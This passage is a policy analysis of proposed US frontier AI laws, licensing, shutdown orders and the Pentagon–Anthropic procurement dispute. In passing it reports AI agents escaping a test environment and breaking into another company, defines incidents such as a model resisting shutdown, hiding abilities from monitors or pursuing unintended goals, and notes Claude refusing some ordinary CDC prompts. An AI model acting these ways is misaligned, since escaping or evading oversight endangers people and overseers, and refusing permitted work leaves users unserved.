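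Larger developers would have more duties. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and report any critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Large developers would also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow the framework. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test probably would not miss a startup that spends billions before it sells anything, as California's revenue test can.

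The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. This private body, licensed by the under secretary, would judge whether their precautions are good enough. That is harder to judge than whether a company follows its own plan, and neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires an outsider to assess it. The organization would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

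Its standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would probably struggle to apply this consistently, because deciding whether faster drug research justifies a small chance of a pandemic, for example, is as much a political judgment as a technical one.

The developer would still choose and pay the organization. As the bill's main safeguard, the under secretary must revoke an organization's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the failure and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill also shields these organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify developers, and certified companies would gain some protection in court. AB 1405 proposed a public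 register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct.

The FRONTIER Act would impose fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation of its reporting and audit duties. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation would equal about 0.9 percent of revenue for as long as the violation lasted. The bill doesn't protect whistleblowers, although the June draft it was based on did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that employees could use the bill's confidential reporting channel but "just can't keep their job afterward".

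### The dispute over federal override

Section 9(b) is the most contested part of the bill. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. States could still regulate how businesses and customers use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

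Developers might be free of the state duties for a time before the federal ones bind them. Section 9 has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, and the under secretary would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel.

Supporters of an override had already tried several other routes. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that federal rules can override a conflicting state AI law even without saying so explicitly.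 The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

Political pressure has worked faster than the courts. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate.

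In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said it would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The July bill covered fewer subjects, which won over some critics of the draft. But it dropped the three-year limit, so the override would be permanent for those subjects.

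The industry argues for federal preemption on grounds of cost and consistency. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a December 1 panel that states may define AI products differently and that conflicting rules hurt smaller businesses most. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The concern about small businesses is fair for AI rules in general but has little to do with the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

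Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker behind HB 286, replied on the same panel that states can test approaches that Congress can learn from. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. But he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act covers. The two sides may be closer on these laws than on AI regulation as a whole, if the federal duties are strong.

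On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would set only a federal minimum, leaving more protective state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

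If federal law set a minimum standard, courts would have to decide whether the state or federal law was more protective. The FRONTIER Act gives a company three days to report an incident, while SB 53 gives it 15. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the federal bill as introduced does not. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and keep the stronger provisions, or it could compare them as a whole. Until courts decided, companies would be uncertain which rules applied.

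The full text of the rewrite was still unpublished in late November, and the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can still veto a bill. Representative Ted Lieu, who is about to join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he, too, wants a federal floor and would reject a ceiling.

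### Whether reports come too late

A more basic objection to all these laws is that a regulator who relies on reports learns of a danger only after it has appeared, and may not understand the reports. California, for example, sends its reports to an office that usually deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the objection about timing. OpenAI noticed it only after a week, and both American deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. A report would therefore have been due about 10 days after the break-in under the FRONTIER Act and about 22 days after it under SB 53's 15-day rule, long after the agents had finished.

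SB 53 might not have required a report. It counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a rival state stole the network-attacking model, the developer would have no duty under this clause to tell California unless someone died or was injured. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition for both kinds of incident. Lieu's separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a different gap. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test.

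Defenders of these laws reply that officials can't use stronger powers well until they know what goes wrong and how often. SB 53 makes this case in its opening findings, which state that voluntary reporting has been neither consistent nor sufficient, that timely incident reports let the government monitor and respond to new dangers, and that smaller developers may need further legislation later. The FRONTIER Act links reporting to stronger powers. A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then restrict the model.

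Officials had no such system when they sent the Fable 5 letter. Earlier incident reports and risk assessments would have helped them judge whether the jailbreak was unusual, although they would still have had to decide what to do.

A reporting law won't stop an attack in progress, but licensing officials would be guessing without the information it collects. The law gives them what they need only if the reports include near misses. Engineers learn from failures that hurt nobody, because these are more common and happen before the harmful ones. A law that requires reports only after an injury collects little of this knowledge. SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk come earlier, but they depend on the developer having noticed the risk itself.

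A lack of expertise is easier to fix, since a government can hire specialists and charge developers for them. The FRONTIER Act would fund its register through fees on large developers, but it would leave much of the technical judgment to private organizations.

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymized reports on critical incidents, and another state department must review each year which models and developers the law should cover, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Under the law's definitions, the first incident report could truthfully list no incidents for 2026, even though OpenAI's agents broke into another company that year.

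## Licenses and orders to stop a model

Under a license, a developer must get a public body's approval before it acts, whereas reporting laws let it act first and explain afterward. How much power a license gives the state depends on two details, and bills that look alike often differ on them.

A regulator that accuses a company of breaking a rule has to show the violation, whereas an applicant for a license has to show that its product is safe enough, so doubt counts against the applicant. Systems of advance review also differ in what happens when the official does nothing. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but they may then complete the deal unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court.

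A *license to train* requires approval before a large training run starts. Officials can insist on protection against theft before there are any weights to steal, but they have to judge a plan because the model doesn't exist yet. A *license to release* lets them test the finished model, but the company may already have used it internally for months. A *power to stop* a running system lets an official order the developer to restrict or shut down a model already in use. The government usually has to justify the order, and the model keeps running if officials do nothing. Such an order can't stop copies of published weights from running on other people's machines.

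### An idea from 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the United States should have an agency to license the most capable models. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, research institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described what such a system might involve in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and copies spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, ways to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements that would show officials what companies were building. For enforcement, they considered requiring licenses to release a model and perhaps to develop one, but warned that incumbents might capture the regulator.

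A Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, along with certain chips and rented computing. The bill did not become law, so the Commerce Department had no licensing statute to rely on when it sent the letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. Since then, licensing has had some appeal even to companies that dislike regulation, because a statute would at least specify who can stop a model and on what grounds.

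### A review with a deadline

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for dangerous cyber abilities, as under the June order, and also for abilities that could help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

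The NSA would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the bill works as a license when the NSA answers in time. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, which is more like merger review.

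Suppose the developer of the network-attacking model submits it on March 1. The NSA has until March 31, or April 30 with the extension, to review it. It might recommend that only vetted defenders get the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI chose roughly this limit for Astra, but here the developer would have to accept it. If the NSA has not finished by April 30, the developer may release the full version to everyone. If the rival state steals the weights during the review, the NSA will at least know what capabilities that state has gained.

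The deadline prevents officials from blocking a model by ignoring the application, but it also makes the quality of the review depend on the NSA's staffing. If several developers submit models in the same month, a small team may have to either make recommendations it has barely checked or let a model through untested.

### When the reviewer is an intelligence agency

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is written as a licensing law. Congress would set out the system in a public statute, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the deadline would bind the government as well as the company. But the NSA would probably want to classify its tests, as it does under the June order. A developer that couldn't see a test would find it hard to dispute the result, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA had treated two competitors alike.

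The NSA also has its own uses for these models, as its reported work with Mythos showed, and the bill would give it up to 60 days with each new frontier model before the developer could release it. If the network-attacking model found a flaw during the review that the agency wanted to exploit, the NSA would have a reason to recommend that the public version be kept from finding such flaws. The recommendation might also be right on safety grounds, but nobody outside the agency could tell which reason had decided it.

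Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about cyberattacks, since the NSA knows better than any private tester which attacks work against well-defended networks. Congress could also oversee the government's reviewers. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) identifies him as the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, and the House sent his bill to its Intelligence Committee as well as to Energy and Commerce. But intelligence committees do much of their work in private, so their oversight would reassure Congress more than the public.

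The bill is probably best understood as a license with a security-style arrangement inside it. The Commerce Department could use its regulations to bring it closer to ordinary licensing without revealing the tests, for example by publishing the criteria and requiring the NSA to give developers written reasons.

### Compulsory tests without a pass mark

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a different system a year earlier. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

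This resembles a license to release, but the developer only has to take part and supply what the department asks for. The department would test the model and send the developer a formal report on its risks. The bill sets no passing score and gives the department no power to reject a model. The developer of the network-attacking model could apparently release it the day after receiving an alarming report.

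Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nevertheless calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of its compulsory disclosures and penalties, and predicts that it will grow into active regulation. The bill's sponsors clearly had regulation in mind, since the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

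Under section 5(b)(8) of the bill, the program must also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Officials would only study a takeover and would have no power to carry one out. But by the time they recommended one, the department might already hold copies of the weights, which would make a transfer much easier.

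### Orders to shut a model down

The other approach leaves release decisions to the company and lets officials intervene after something goes wrong. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose training compute would have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could exempt a new model, which earned nothing in the year before its release. The Department of Homeland Security could close that gap, since it would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment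 and then every year.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from running or shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The term includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. It also includes events that may hurt nobody, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

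The secretary of homeland security could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The model's ability to attack networks would therefore not justify an order by itself, but an order might follow if the model, once in use, attacked networks that nobody had told it to attack. If the rival state had stolen the weights, an order could stop the developer's copy but leave the rival state's copy running.

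After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would then check, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the model would stay shut down, whereas before an order a model can run if officials do not respond. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

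A mistaken order would be expensive. An unsuccessful request for reconsideration could take a week, during which a model that earns $10 billion a year would lose about $190 million in sales. Hospitals or power companies that relied on the model might suffer more, so the bill directs officials to consider that risk and suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

### What defiance would cost

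The Kill Switch Act sets maximum fines of $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, or about $110 million a day, those maximums equal about 1.8 percent and 18 percent of revenue.

The company would compare the fine with the profit from the model it had to shut down. If half of the model's revenue is profit, a model with $10 billion in annual revenue makes a profit of about $13.7 million a day, which is less than the maximum fine, so defying the order would lose money. At $14.6 billion in annual revenue, the daily profit equals the maximum fine of $20 million, and above that level defiance would be profitable. The company's lawyers would presumably still object, because the attorney general could also ask a federal court to order compliance, and ignoring a court has far more serious consequences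 than paying a fine.

### A minister's order or a judge's

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating another bill with Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and were still arguing over who should test the models.

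Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The developer would bear part of the burden of proof but would not have to wait for approval. A lot would depend on what counts as "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish.

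Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill. It would let officials block a model only to prevent a disaster that was both foreseeable and imminent, meaning one that would kill or severely injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relies on a Politico report, adds that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the pay did not depend on the results.

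Under this draft, the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model, and no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority. A company that had lost access to its best models because of an unexplained letter had an obvious reason to want this clause. There is also a good general argument for it, since officials would have to give a judge reasons and evidence, and the company could respond to both.

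Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary rather than a judge would issue emergency orders, which could suspend development or internal use as well as deployment, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the main difference between the two is who gives the order. The secretary could act faster, but judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to, so the delay may matter less than the difficulty of proving an imminent danger. In the case of the network-attacking model, officials could easily prove that it can break into a hardened browser, but it would be much harder to prove that it was about to cause a billion dollars in damage while the developer's safeguards still seemed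 to be working.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, found Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier labs had, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes him and points out that the draft would override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic contradicted itself if its draft doesn't count as strong, and critics who share Bullock's view could fairly say that it doesn't.

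None of these bills seems close to passing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus as of December 4 about which ideas would reach a final law, although a kill switch was among the leading ones. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough, which suggests he would veto new rules. According to Lau and colleagues, the incoming Democratic majorities will be at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

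### Objections to licensing

The most common complaint is delay. For a model expected to earn $10 billion a year, a 30-day review postpones about $820 million in sales, and a 60-day review about $1.6 billion. Network defenders also have to wait for a tool that could find flaws in their systems. If each substantial update needs a separate 30-day review, a developer that makes six a year could spend about half the year waiting.

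A government review doesn't have to delay a release by its full length, because officials can test a model while the company finishes its own checks. About four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning about Astra's abilities and the model's release, so a 30-day review that started with the warning would have ended within a few days of the release, while a 60-day review would have delayed it by about a month. Gottheimer responds to the charge of stifling innovation by saying the country should "win the race the right way", but that doesn't settle how long a review should take. The deadline in his bill, combined with a narrow definition of a substantial change, is a stronger answer.

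Another objection is that the biggest companies will capture the system. They can afford lawyers and months of testing, they know the officials, and they can help design tests that suit their models. A license may therefore protect them from competitors as much as it protects the public. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted, and that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people are high.

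High thresholds would partly address this objection by exempting startups with cheap models from the license, but they wouldn't help a new company that spends heavily to catch up with the leaders. Events in 2026 also suggest that incumbents may prefer weak oversight to a license that keeps competitors out. Musk and Zuckerberg, who both run frontier developers, lobbied against a 90-day review, and Anthropic's draft makes it harder for officials to stop a model. Public criteria and government testers who don't depend on the companies for their pay would help against both kinds of capture.

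A third difficulty is that thresholds go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may eventually be as dangerous as one above that threshold is today. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement prevents officials from extending their own powers, but it could leave an obsolete threshold in place for years.

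The Kill Switch Act sets its limit in dollars, so the limit may loosen as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that price, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price per operation halves, the same money buys 1.4 × 10²⁶, which doubles the limit while developers are learning to build more capable models with less computing power. Yearly updates could correct this. A test of what the model can do would stay useful longer than a limit set in dollars or operations, but officials would have to examine a model before they knew whether the law covered it. A sensible compromise is probably to use computing power to decide which models officials examine, and test results to decide which ones need approval.

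The objection about internal use is the hardest to answer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, and the NSA's review would come only before release or deployment. A license of that kind would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and the Kill Switch Act might not cover it either. The act excludes structured testing, though a lawyer could argue that the agents left that testing when they escaped their controlled environment. But the act also covers only technology that companies offer to others, and one of the models was unreleased.

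Some lawmakers therefore want the government to intervene earlier. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, and would bar the release of superintelligence. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring, is the ability to get into secured systems without authorization. The network-attacking model already has this ability. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until certain federal safeguards are in place.

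A pause would cover a developer's internal use of its models, but it would also stop harmless work, and officials would have to decide which projects could resume before anyone could test the results. A narrower option is to license the developer's facilities and procedures, somewhat as nuclear regulators license a plant before it operates. A company would have to show that its test environments can contain a powerful agent before running one, and inspectors could check this without predicting what the next model will be able to do. The inspectors would need access to the company's computers during the work, and they would have to approve experiments that the company now conducts in private.

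## Government purchasing as a means of control

A government that buys from a developer can pressure it without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing or shutdown law. The government chooses what to buy and on what terms, and a company that wants the sale has to accept those terms.

A contract can specify which version of a model the supplier must deliver, who may use it and for what. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse and lose only that sale. It stands to lose much more if the agency can also bar it from future work or tell other contractors to stop using its products. A firm that uses an excluded model to write military software must then give up either the model or the military contract.

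Revenue from a government contract matters little to the biggest developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements of the same size that summer. Such an agreement averages at most $100 million a year, which is less than a day's revenue for a developer that brings in $40 billion a year. The government can cost a developer far more by applying pressure through other contractors, because many ordinary companies hold defense contracts.

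A *supply chain risk designation* creates that pressure. It is an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows an agency to exclude the supplier from its purchases, including the parts that subcontractors provide. *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (Tannenbaum, 2026) explains how a standard clause in federal contracts extends the exclusion to other companies. A contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses the excluded products on the job, report any use within three business days and submit a plan for dealing with it within ten. The clause covers tools the contractor uses to do the work, even if the government never receives them.

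### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest account of the dispute that followed is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The ruling rests mostly on facts neither side contested.

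Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in place.

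In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The administration did not issue its national security directive on military and intelligence use of AI until early June. By then, the department had been demanding the clause for months and had already excluded Anthropic over it.

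Dario Amodei gave separate reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection could weaken as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location and purchase records that nobody had the time to piece together, and have a model turn them into a profile of every person in a city. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. Even if that is true, the disagreement mattered, because the Pentagon could change its intentions without amending the contract.

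Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

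### From two posts to two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

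Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped a cloud company with a defense contract from renting computers to Anthropic, which needs them to train its models. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban, but agencies and companies had already acted. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing finance regulator moved to drop Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though that work was unrelated to defense.

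On March 4 Anthropic received two formal letters, each based on a different law. The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers a wider range of the Pentagon's technology purchases. The first designation rested entirely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On the morning the letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

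### One quarrel in two courts

Challenges under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, one there and one in California. In the California case, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 suspending the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, reports that the government's main purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products to its lists on April 3.

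The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, and on April 8 it declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude whatever happened in the California case.

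In her final judgment on August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what section 3252 allows. She rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling also covered eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

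On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

Different wording in the two laws explains some of the conflict. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no reason to think that an American company openly arguing over contract terms was an adversary. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. In its later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said the majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, an openly announced safety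 restriction can count as manipulation, and the government doesn't have to show ill intent.

The judges also looked at different stages of the model's life. Lin concentrated on the period after delivery, when Anthropic can't change the model or switch it off, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government had also stopped relying on its claim about hidden access. The majority in Washington considered what happened before delivery to be enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability, in theory, to supply updates. A developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals stay in the weights after delivery even if the developer has no remote access.

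In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin gave the refusals little weight because Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem and nobody at the agency seemed to suspect malice. The majority took the model's record of refusals more seriously and also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk quotes Katsas as saying the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

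None of this explains why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Michael's memo supports her finding, because he wrote that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that its advocacy played no part. The California case also covered the angry posts and the ban on all commerce, which make retaliation easier to see. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, over the same dispute, so the courts seem to have reached opposite conclusions about his motive.

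They also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that a domestic company must get notice and a chance to reply before such a designation, except in an emergency. The majority in Washington accepted prompt notice afterward, and treated the department's failure to follow the statute's earlier steps as harmless because following them would not have changed the outcome. The official had already announced that his decision was final, and this test makes a skipped hearing easier to excuse the more firmly an official has made up his mind.

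On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have answered yet.

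### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument starts with democratic responsibility. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's managers. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander would have to know several companies' rules as well as the laws of war. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a military planner it meant having to call a supplier during an attack.

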